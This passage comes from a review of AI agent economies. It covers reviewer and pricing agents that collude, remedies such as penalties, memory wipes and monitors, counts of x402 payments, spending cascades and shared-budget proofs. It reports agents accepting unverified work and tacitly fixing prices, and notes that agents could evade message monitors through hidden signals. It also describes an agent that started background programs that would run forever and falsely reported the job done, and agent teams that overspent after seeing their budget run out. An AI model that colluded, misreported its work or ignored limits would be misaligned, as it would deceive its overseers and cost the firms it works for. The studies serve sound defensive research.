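*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests this with a shorter message channel and code-checking tasks. Each pair of agents plays until both have accepted unverified work in two episodes. Cahyono saves the pair's history at that point, then resumes it several times with one thing changed, so that every remedy starts from the same history. The study covers 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs.

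The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted work without the complete log.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
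| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward seems necessary to start the behavior. Stopping the reward after collusion had started did little to end it. Most pairs also kept accepting without the log when each such acceptance lost them 10 points, even though accepting this way could then never earn more than rejecting. The penalty tests lasted only four episodes, which may have been too few for agents to work out the cause of an unexplained loss. An audit message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6 Luna but much less well on the other two models.

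When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, the pair no longer colluded because the newcomer always rejected unverified work. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, collusion formed in only 2 of 15 GPT-6 Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model family.

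Wiping both memories ended collusion if the reward had stopped. Wiping only part of them was less dependable because different models relied on different parts. Deleting past chat ended collusion between GPT-6 Luna agents, reduced it to 45% of episodes between Gemini agents, and had no effect on DeepSeek agents.

The most direct remedy was to repair the message channel so that complete logs could get through. Cahyono then planted faults in one agent's work and counted how often the other accepted it. The GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces, and the Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The colluding agents could evidently still review work properly when they had the evidence. This measure isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the table, which count all unverified acceptances, including those of good work.

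Two smaller tests suggest limits to the problem. When an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether the log had arrived, none of them lied to protect a partner, even though the partner lost points when they told the truth. When GPT-6 Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. That test used only five histories, but it suggests that collusion may not be equally persistent in every kind of work.

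Cahyono also tried the method in two markets, but neither gave a usable test. In a two-seller pricing game, new agents opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding seller raised prices. In an auction, every group kept its last price even after the sellers' memories were wiped, because the sellers could copy that price from the public record of trades. It is still unknown whether price fixing among agents would persist as strongly as the reviewers' behavior did.

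### When approval releases a payment

None of these agents handled money, but the results matter for a firm that pays once a reviewer accepts the work. Suppose the firm in the rent-report example pays a data-cleaning agent 2 dollars for each accepted file, and 13 of 100 files are faulty. The firm pays 200 dollars, including 26 for faulty files, if the reviewer accepts everything, and withholds the 174 dollars it owes for good files if the reviewer rejects everything because it can't see the logs. Storing the logs where the reviewer can open them would help the firm more than threatening either agent with a fine.

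Replacing the data-cleaning agent might not protect the firm. In the game, replacement ended collusion because both agents had to accept and the newcomer refused. But a payment often needs only one approval, and the remaining agent kept approving unverified work more than half the time. If the payment is final, as a stablecoin transfer usually is, the firm can't reverse it after discovering the problem. The firm could reduce this risk by starting a new reviewer with an empty memory after an incident, or by having ordinary software block payment until the complete log arrives.

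### Rewarding evidence

A firm that scores its reviewers could try to fix the incentive by penalising them heavily for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how heavy the penalty would have to be. In their example, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unseen stops paying only when

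λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The extra penalty has to be about 11 points when the workers are 87% accurate, 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. As the workers become more accurate, a careless reviewer gets caught less often, so the firm would have to keep raising the penalty.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depend on the evidence. The model loses 1 point whenever it accepts work without the log, even if the work turns out to be good, and loses nothing for rejecting it. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 point, so there is still a reason to obtain and read it. A separate reward for the model's own task keeps its work from getting worse as it learns to review strictly.

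After this training, the share of episodes in which both Qwen3.6-27B agents accepted unverified work fell from 65% to 1%. Their success rate on their own tasks barely changed, from 87% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent still rarely accepted work without the log, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts. It received the same misleading feedback during the tests as before, but rarely acted on it.

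The improvement was smaller when logs could be sent. Trained agents still accepted without a complete word-for-word log in 33% of verdicts, compared with 47.5% before training. Under a looser check that ignored formatting, the share fell from 35% to 21%. Many of those acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete, so they may have done little harm. The larger obstacle is that many firms rent their models from a provider, so they can write the payment rule but can't retrain the models in this way.

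### Warnings, fines and new sellers

A buyer has even less control over sellers that belong to someone else. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three ways to bring prices down in the standard two-seller market, with DeepSeek-V3.1 setting the prices. The first adds a warning to the agents' instructions that the market is monitored. The second reduces a seller's profit:

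profit after damages = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection and the overcharge both grow when prices stay above the competitive level. The agents don't know the formula and see only the lower profit. The third remedy adds a seller that picks its prices at random around the old competitive price.

| Condition | Average price | Compared with the competitive price |
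|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 17% above |
| Warning | 1.58 | 7% above |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 2% above |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 4% below |

The ranking is tentative, since it comes from one model and seven runs per condition. The third seller also competes for customers, so prices would have fallen somewhat even if the original pair had never coordinated. The comparison in the last row allows for this by using a lower competitive price of 1.38.

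These results come from agents told to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. Under different instructions, which mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales, the average price was only 1.40 without any remedy. Prices were therefore lower with a reminder about ordinary competition than with a warning about monitoring. But a seller has little reason to choose the wording that is best for its customers. Keppo and colleagues make the same point about instructions that forbid collusion, and add that an authority may be unable to check whether a firm uses them.

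*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to prevent collusion between two firms that each made two products and could divide the market by taking one product each. A written ban brought no reliable improvement. Adding a program that watched for signs of market division and issued warnings, fines and temporary suspensions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. Fines took 35%, 75% or all of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and firms could earn credits by returning to competition.

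That is strong evidence that agents respond to penalties they can see and understand. It is less clear that customers gained as much as the figures suggest, because the program penalised specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Firms might learn to keep both low while harming customers in some other way. The program also saw every firm's output, which few outsiders could do in a real market.

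Some penalties for AI agents would make little sense for a human cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests cutting off an agent's messages, shortening its planning horizon, taking away shared memory or tools, and excluding it from the network. Cahyono's results give some support to the memory penalty but suggest that a partial wipe would be risky. Exclusion would work only if the agent's owner couldn't return with a new wallet.

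### Reading messages and written reasoning

Monitoring is most useful when agents discuss their plans openly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had an overseeing model read messages between five sellers and warn them that colluders would lose their licences. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, although some sellers still tried to signal within the limit.

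The effect of oversight vanished when a message from the boss threatened to shut down sellers that didn't keep their profit margins up. Prices were then 96.16 with oversight and 96.26 without it, so an owner who sets harsh profit targets can apparently cancel out the monitoring. Without the boss's threat, average prices were close to the competitive price of 90 even before monitoring and well below it afterwards, so the drop isn't a clean measure of how much collusion the overseer prevented. The sellers ran GPT-4.1, and newer models might respond differently to threats from the overseer or the boss.

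*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against training agents to avoid the messages that a monitor flags. The agents could learn to coordinate through hidden signals or prices alone while their messages looked innocent. Message limits have the same weakness, since sellers that can see each other's prices may not need messages to collude.

Another idea is to read the reasoning an agent writes before it sets a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three sellers. They compared the causes agents mentioned in their reasoning with those that best predicted their prices. They also checked whether agents that wrote about cooperating or competing priced accordingly.

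Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the monopoly profit, capturing 98% of the extra profit available to two colluding sellers. Its reasoning was a poor guide to what caused its prices, but it wrote openly that it wanted to cooperate. GPT-5 captured 56% of the extra profit, and its explanations matched its pricing better than any other model's. Checking only for misleading explanations would therefore have missed GPT-5, one of the more collusive models.

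Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that written reasoning can't serve as a safeguard on its own. The reasoning can still be useful, since an inspector who looked for cooperative language would have had good reason to investigate Sonnet. But talk of cooperation or retaliation can also mislead. In Tran and Yu's tests, several agents wrote about price wars, but only GPT-5.2 answered a price cut with one of its own. Written plans are better used to choose which sellers to test than to decide whether they are colluding.

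The records needed for such a test may also be spread across several companies. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, that no single firm's records can settle whether agents collude. None of the studies they reviewed had recorded coordination between firms in a live market. A marketplace that sees all the sellers' prices could spot a pattern more easily than one buyer could, but it would still need access to the agents themselves to learn how they would react to a price cut.

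### What competition law can reach

Competition law mainly targets agreements. The US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union and British law also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal deal. These rules would apply fairly well to the vending-machine agents that emailed one another about minimum prices, if real companies had deployed them. They are a poor fit for the Claude sellers in Lee's experiment, which never agreed to anything, and Tran and Yu note that competition law may not reach such tacit collusion.

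Extending the law to every high price would cause other problems. Sellers need to watch and respond to rivals' prices to compete, so a ban on responding could prevent price cuts as well as price wars. A ban on charging more than the competitive price would require a court to work out that price. Researchers can calculate it because they wrote the demand formula, but a court would have to estimate it from disputed evidence about costs and customers. The forced-cut audit could show that an agent punishes its rivals, but not that the agent's owner had agreed to anything.

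California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts the use of a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to sue under the state's competition act, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

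AB 325 could matter most for sellers that rent their pricing agents from the same vendor, which resembles Tian's experiment with shared instructions. A buyer could point to the common software as part of its case, but sharing software isn't illegal in itself, and the buyer would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Two sellers that separately installed agents and never pressured anyone could keep charging 4 dollars for a 2-dollar file without clearly breaking the law.

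## Payment records and reports of runaway spending

Laboratory markets can't show how much AI agents buy in practice, or how often their owners pay more than they meant to. Payments over x402 leave a public record on a blockchain, so outsiders can count them, but the record doesn't include anyone's budget. Evidence of overspending comes mostly from bug reports and faults in agents' code.

### Counting x402 payments

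Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 settlements on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The settlements totaled 44.1 million dollars, an average of about 32 cents each.

Even this total required some judgement, because the blockchain doesn't label x402 payments. They look like any other transfer that an intermediary submits with the owner's signed permission. Ling and colleagues counted such a transfer only if it came through one of 30 known facilitators. Without that condition, the total would have been 772 million dollars. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted a signed payment would have given 42 billion dollars.

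The next problem was to separate trade from money circulating within one group of wallets. Investigators of fake trading on exchanges look for automated traders, identical amounts and wallets that got their first money from the same place. But honest agents can show all three signs. They run automatically, they may pay the same tenth of a cent for every call to a service, and a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on what they call value closure, tracing whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

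To find the groups, they linked wallets that had the same dedicated funder or whose addresses shared a pattern too unlikely to be chance. An exchange didn't count as a dedicated funder, because it sends money to thousands of unrelated people. They then traced the money into the wallets, from the wallets to the seller, and out of the seller's wallet.

Suppose someone gives 100 wallets 50 dollars each, and every wallet pays its 50 dollars to the same seller. If the seller returns the 5,000 dollars to the original funder, the group can repeat the process with the same money. After ten rounds, the blockchain shows 50,000 dollars of purchases, although nobody outside the group has received any money.

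The test sorts payments into three classes:

| Class | What the record shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and seller are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside any group found for the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

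Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, about a fifth of all payments in the census, and then stopped within two seconds of one another.

Such payments cost the people behind them almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimated the fees for the entire census at about 356,000 dollars by one method and 143,000 by another. Public rankings order services by number of payments, so the payments can also raise a service's rank. When Coinbase, the largest facilitator, introduced a charge per payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall. Some of the big groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the charge may not fully explain the fall.

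### How much of it could be independent trade

At most 20.3 million dollars, everything outside the fictitious class, could have been independent trade. Excluding internal payments as well reduces that limit to 12.8 million. At the low end, 187,861 dollars of the unattributed money, or about 670 dollars a day, reached a seller listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

The true amount could be below the lower figure, because finding no link between a buyer and a listed seller doesn't prove that they are strangers, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge. It could also be well above the lower figure, because a business can sell to agents without appearing in the catalogue. The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, and there is no good way to narrow the range from blockchain data.

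In a study by Ling and colleagues, seven people labelled a sample of 500 paying wallets by their behaviour. Models trained on those labels classified 88% of the wallets in the unattributed class as behaving like manufactured traffic. This figure is unreliable because the labellers had to rely on signs that honest agents also show.

The internal class is the hardest to interpret. Its largest group belongs to the operator lnpay. One funder supplied 337 wallets with 40 or 50 dollars each, the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the 415,765 dollars that address received went back to the funder. This looks like the circular scheme above, but a legitimate custodian, which holds wallets for customers, could produce much the same pattern. Its customers might pay by card while it fills their wallets from its own account and moves tokens between its own addresses to track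 usage. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page to explain how custodial wallets work. They make no claim about whether lnpay has real customers, and argue only that its transfers aren't sales between independent parties.

Some groups are based only on shared funding, the weakest clue. Treating all of these groups as possibly independent would reduce the fictitious and internal share of payments from 85% to 72%, so the main finding holds even with a fair amount of error in the grouping.

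A blockchain also can't show why a payment happened or whether the seller delivered anything. Bug reports suggest that payment and delivery don't always match. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found nine reports of payment failures among 377 engineering problems in public agent projects. One service kept finished work available after settlement had failed, another ran a paid job after verifying the payment but never collected the money, and a third rejected a valid payment.

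The record also doesn't show whether an AI decided to buy, though the timing of payments gives a hint. Wallets that paid listed services were usually active in a particular part of the day, while those in the fictitious and internal classes tended to pay at an even rate around the clock. The payments most likely to be real demand may therefore follow someone's working hours, with a person triggering the purchases. But a program that runs once a day would produce the same pattern.

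The number of sellers also looks small. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 resources payable on Base in June 2026, but they shared only 811 receiving addresses. Of these, 249 had ever earned 10 dollars or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 still answered with a request for payment.

### Why other counts differ

Two other studies from 2026 seem to describe a livelier economy or a different one, largely because they counted different things.

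| | Ling and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 280 days to 23 June | 30 days to early August | Late January to 13 May |
| What they counted | x402 payments on Base | x402 payments on Base | Registered agents and reviews on three blockchains |
| Total | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | 11.6 million payments, $639,049 | About 173,000 agents, over 150,000 reviews |
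| Linked wallets | Grouped by funder | Not grouped | Grouped among reviewers |

Jin and colleagues found about 388,000 payments a day, compared with the 145,500 a day Ling and colleagues measured for January to June. The average payment was only 5.5 cents. Activity may well have increased over the summer, but the two teams also used different lists of facilitators, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

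Jin and colleagues' description of a market with a broad base of sellers is doubtful. They counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers without grouping wallets by owner, and the earlier census had found only 811 addresses behind the whole catalogue. Either most sellers advertise somewhere else, or many of the wallets counted as sellers belong to a few operators. The census also found about four payers for every recipient, whereas Jin and colleagues found five recipients for every payer. Such a large change in a few months probably reflects which operators were active more than the structure of the market.

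*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where agents can list themselves and collect reviews. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service. At least 94.9% of the reviews were not backed by a payment on the blockchain.

This also weakens one of Jin and colleagues' findings. They take reviews as evidence that people use the reputation system, and Base had by far the most, about ten per registered agent. But Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of the reviewers on Base as part of coordinated groups. Faking a review there typically cost about a quarter of a cent. Because the system puts almost no limit on the size of a score, a single review could lower the average of an agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to zero. A firm choosing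 between sellers of rental listings would learn little from such ratings.

Even simple totals disagree. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 registered agents on Base in May, while Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 in August.

Adoption figures from companies have the same problems, usually with less explanation. According to Ling and colleagues, commercial trackers have reported x402 volumes that differed tenfold for the same 30 days. A company could truthfully announce that x402 had handled 100 million payments even if most of the money had only moved between its operators' own wallets.

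None of these records would show that an agent was spending out of control. If it paid a stranger for the same file 10,000 times, the payments would fall into the unattributed class and look like healthy demand.

### How one-dollar limits become 1,555 dollars

A spending cascade can grow very fast even if every agent obeys its limit.

Imagine a firm that lets each of its agents spend 1 dollar. The first agent spends its dollar and starts three sub-tasks. A new agent tries each sub-task, fails, and hands over to another new agent for a second attempt, so the first agent has caused six others to start. Each of those does the same, and this continues until there are four levels below the first agent. The total is

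1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 dollars

More generally, if each agent may spend *c* and causes *m* others to start, and there are *d* levels below the first agent, then

total = c × (1 + m + m² + … + mᵈ)

Here *m* is the number of sub-tasks multiplied by the number of attempts. Changing one part of the example at a time gives:

| Change | Agents started by each agent | Levels below the first | Total spending |
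|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | $1,555 |
| One level fewer | 6 | 3 | $259 |
| Two levels fewer | 6 | 2 | $43 |
| One attempt per sub-task | 3 | 4 | $121 |
| Three attempts per sub-task | 9 | 4 | $7,381 |
| Two sub-tasks instead of three | 4 | 4 | $341 |
| Limit of 50 cents per agent | 6 | 4 | $777.50 |
| One shared limit of $100 | 6 | 4 | At most $100 |

Removing a single level cuts the bill by five-sixths, while halving every agent's limit only halves it. Allowing a second attempt raises the total from 121 dollars to 1,555, because the cost doubles again at each level. The lowest level accounts for 83% of the money, so most of the spending happens far from the person who set the task.

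This worst case assumes that every sub-task needs its second attempt and every agent spends its full dollar. If only a quarter of the sub-tasks needed a second attempt, the total would average about 269 dollars, which is still a lot for a firm that thought of its limit as 1 dollar. By comparison, the average buyer in Jin and colleagues' data spent about 38 dollars in a month.

A shared limit is the only change in the table that caps total spending without restricting how the agents organise their work. The firm could get the same protection by making each agent fund its helpers out of its own allowance, so that the whole tree of agents could never spend more than the first agent's dollar.

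Agents with a shared spending limit can still waste the money. If they start one level at a time, the first three levels use 43 of the 100 dollars. The remaining 57 dollars pay for about a quarter of the agents on the next level and none on the last. If the last level does the work the firm wanted, the firm has spent all 100 dollars on preparation.

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem among people who use AI services. Usage limits often cut off a model in the middle of a job, and users complain that much of what they paid for is unfinished. The paper also repeats an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's AI budget. The course's shared limit capped total spending but didn't reserve any of the budget for the other students, so a group needs a rule for dividing the money as well as a limit on the total.

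Under one promising rule, a model estimates how much each task would improve with more money, and an ordinary optimisation program then divides the budget. In experiments that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report, this preserved more of the quality of a run with no spending limit than letting the model divide the budget itself, and the advantage grew as the budget got smaller.

### Loops in one agent and loops between agents

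Many reports of runaway agents involve no cascade. An agent may repeat a step that keeps failing, so its spending grows steadily until it reaches a limit on its total. Two agents that keep answering each other can also run up a bill, but a limit on either one would stop them. Individual limits don't stop a cascade because each new agent gets its own allowance.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches code for endless loops, in which an agent could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public agent projects. It flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects.

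One of these was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt lengthens the conversation, so later attempts can cost more. In another project, a planner keeps asking a model for a plan until the program can read the reply.

The largest categories were unlimited retries (17 cases) and repeated tool calls (16). Another 14 cases were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns, and five involved delegation, evaluation or similar arrangements. Most of these faults could therefore arise with a single agent, though a substantial minority involve a group.

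The scan found such loops in only 0.7% of the projects. The true share is probably higher, because the scan covered eight frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents, and could find only loops that are visible in the code. These loops could run up a bill, but the researchers didn't observe any bills. A loop with no formal limit may still end after two rounds because the model gives a usable answer.

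Hou and colleagues also explain that an existing limit on an inner agent's turns may not prevent runaway spending, because it doesn't restrict how often an outer loop starts that agent again. As in the cascade, but on a smaller scale, every run stays within its limit while the number of runs is unlimited.

### Sixty-three reported overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the best collection of actual cases. Khan searched the public bug trackers of 21 agent projects and confirmed 63 reports of overspending between 2023 and April 2026. Another 47 entries in the catalogue don't clearly report an overrun. Most of these are requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing. Judging by the examples, the money was spent on model calls, so the catalogue provides little evidence about agents that buy from strangers.

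One user lost about 2,150 dollars, the largest loss reported. That is most of the money recorded in the catalogue, so a total or an average would not represent a typical case well. Another user spent 235 dollars in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had got stuck repeatedly condensing its own conversation. In a third case, a component meant to observe an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

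Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see or that the software misreported | 22 |
| Ever longer text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that multiplied the cost | 6 |

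These numbers are rough. They cover the 47 supplementary entries as well as the confirmed overruns, and a second person who sorted the same entries agreed with Khan only moderately. Still, delegation is the only category that by definition involves groups of agents, and it contains a tenth of the entries. On this evidence, ordinary retries are a more common source of complaints than cascades.

However, the two can combine. The cascade example would have cost 121 dollars without retries, so a fault that is minor in a single agent can be ruinous in a tree of agents.

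Limiting the number of steps an agent may take is a poor way to limit its spending, because one step can cost many times more than another. Many frameworks set step limits, and developers sometimes treat them as spending limits. In Khan's tests, agents with step limits overshot a small dollar budget many times over.

### The nine-day conversation

The best-known case of agents keeping each other busy comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small set of agents misbehave. The agents had email, a chat server and lasting memory.

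When some of the agents kept replying to each other, the researchers first thought they had an endless loop. The agents' owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. It then turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to continue.

They tried four times to cause a real loop. In the first attempt, an agent called Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash had to update a file and watch the same file for changes. It started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done. The third attempt produced a confused conversation in which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but Flux ended it after about six minutes.

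The fourth attempt worked. Someone who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. In that time the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents were following an instruction that had no end, so their exchange was less spontaneous than it sounds when Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite it as an "infinite discussion". They used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost only 60 cents at 10 dollars per million. A single coding agent in the *HiveMind* incident described earlier used 45,000 tokens before it failed.

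The lack of control in this case is more worrying than the cost, because a stranger was able to make the agents spend their owner's resources for over a week. The cost could have been high if each reply had required a paid search or if the agents had been able to hire others. The background programs are also a concern because they would have kept running after the conversation ended.

### Groups that overspend without a loop

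A group can also exceed its budget because its members don't know what the others have spent. In *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a thread on the forum for the agent framework CrewAI, a developer describes agents that delegate research to one another and can each decide to pay for outside services. Nothing stops a sub-agent from buying three more searches if the first three aren't good enough, and none of the agents can see the group's total spending. The developer was worried about this but didn't report a loss.

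Another participant tested a simple version with two programs and a budget of 500 units. When each program kept its own count, they spent 1,000 in total. When they shared a single record, they stopped at 500. The participant builds a tool for this purpose and so has an interest in the result, but the test is easy to repeat and its result is unsurprising.

A third contributor warns that refusing a payment can create another retry loop, because an agent that treats the refusal as an ordinary error may just try again. The refusal should therefore include a message that the budget is exhausted and that retrying won't help.

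Even a shared record can go wrong when a message gets lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to rental listings. A firm has money for two files and lets two agents buy one each. The second agent buys its file. The first sends a payment but receives no reply, so the orchestrator assumes the purchase failed and gives the money to the second agent, which buys another file. Then the first payment goes through. The firm has bought three files on a budget for two, although every decision looked reasonable at the time. The example is hypothetical, but lost replies are common enough on the internet that a payment system has to expect them.

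### Why incident lists mislead

Khan's catalogue shows that similar overruns have happened in many separate projects, but it can't show how often they happen because its method was likely to find failures. Khan chose projects partly because they offered a spending limit or had a bug report about runaway costs, then searched for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop".

As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without selecting for complaints about cost and found possible cases in 12 of them, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to a few badly built frameworks. The check was less careful than the main study because only one person classified the cases, and more than half of them were classified from just a title and a first comment. The 60% figure is the share of projects with at least one possible case, not the share of users who overspend.

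Other gaps make the problem look smaller than it is. The catalogue includes only English-language projects with public bug trackers and at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A company that receives an unexpectedly large bill for its private system has little reason to publish it. Users may also pay without noticing, particularly when the software reports costs badly, which is one of the most common causes in the catalogue.

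The number of entries in the catalogue rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then, which may partly explain the increase. The catalogue ends in April 2026, before Mastercard launched its payment service for machines, so it could not include problems with the newest ways for agents to pay.

Khan reports no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. But people rarely file a bug report when a spending limit works, so a collection of complaints would miss most of the limits that prevented overruns.

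## Proofs about budgets that several agents share

Unlike bug reports, a proof can show that a spending limit will hold in the future, for any number of agents and any order of payments, as long as the real system meets the proof's assumptions.

### Why separate checks fail

Suppose the firm in the rent-report example has 10 dollars left. The research agent wants a data package that costs 6 dollars, and the forecasting agent wants computing time that also costs 6. Each agent checks that 6 is less than 10 and pays, so the firm spends 12. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that two or more agents can always exceed a shared budget in this way if each checks only its own spending. The proof needs only one case, in which one agent spends the whole budget while another spends a single unit. Both payments are valid when the agents check them, but the total is one unit over budget. Checking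 more carefully doesn't help, because neither agent's records contain the other's payment.

An obvious remedy is to show every agent the running total. Heng tried this on TeamBench, a set of tasks for three-agent teams in which a planner decides how to do the job, an executor runs the commands, and a verifier inspects the outcome. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol. One task allowed the whole team 20 commands, and each arrangement had five attempts.

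| Arrangement | Attempts over the limit | Median number of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 70 |
| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| Executor gets 14 commands, verifier gets 6 | 0 of 5 | 20 or fewer |

The theorem doesn't fully explain the second row. If each of three agents runs one command at a time, a race for the last command could bring the team's total to 22 at most. The median was 29, which suggests that the agents saw the budget run out and carried on. Agents may therefore overspend because they don't know what the others have spent or because they ignore the total when they do know it, and a firm can deal with both problems by using software that refuses any payment over the budget.

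Refusing commands didn't seem to hurt the work. Teams under the hard limit scored 0.874 for partial progress, and ordinary teams scored 0.860. Teams with fixed shares scored 0.960, but the test applied one fewer restriction to them, so the higher score may have little to do with the shares. Five attempts at one task are enough to show that the limit worked, but too few to compare quality.

In an earlier round, Heng had added a limit that made no difference because it counted entries in the task's internal ledger, while the teams ran too many shell commands, between 22 and 67. A firm could make the same mistake by capping its agents' data purchases when most of its money goes to model calls.

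### A common ledger or separate shares

Both arrangements that worked on TeamBench are old ideas from databases. With a common ledger, one authoritative record checks every payment against the total and refuses any that doesn't fit. With escrow shares, the firm divides the budget beforehand and sets aside a part for each agent that no other agent can spend. If agent *i* spends *sᵢ* and its share is *Bᵢ*, the proof for escrow takes one line:

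if every sᵢ ≤ Bᵢ and the shares add up to B, then the total of all sᵢ ≤ B

The two methods waste money in different circumstances. The table shows how much of the 10 dollars two agents would spend, assuming neither can split its purchase into smaller ones.

| Method | Both want 6 | One wants 8, the other 1 | Both want 4, but the network is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks only its own spending | 12 | 9 | 8 |
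| Common ledger | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Escrow shares of 5 each | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The ledger makes good use of the money as long as the agents can reach it. When both want 6 dollars, it approves whichever request arrives first and leaves 4 dollars for the other agent. But the ledger is a single point of failure, so nobody can pay if it goes down. Every payment also has to wait for the ledger, which may matter for agents that make thousands of payments of a fraction of a cent.

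Escrow shares keep working when the network is down, but they can leave money unusable. In the first column, the firm has 10 dollars but can't make either 6-dollar purchase. Shares of 8 and 2 would work in the second column, but the firm would have to know the agents' needs in advance, which is the usual difficulty with central planning.

### Dividing a budget down the delegation tree

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each agent a contract that states its task, its tools, its deadline and how much it may consume. Their conservation rule applies separately to each resource, such as dollars, tokens or web searches:

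total used by all agents ≤ budget of the whole group

An orchestrator may not hand out sub-contracts whose budgets add up to more than its own. The same limit applies to each sub-agent that hires others, so adding agents never increases the total budget. The 1,555-dollar spending cascade described earlier was possible only because every new agent received an additional dollar.

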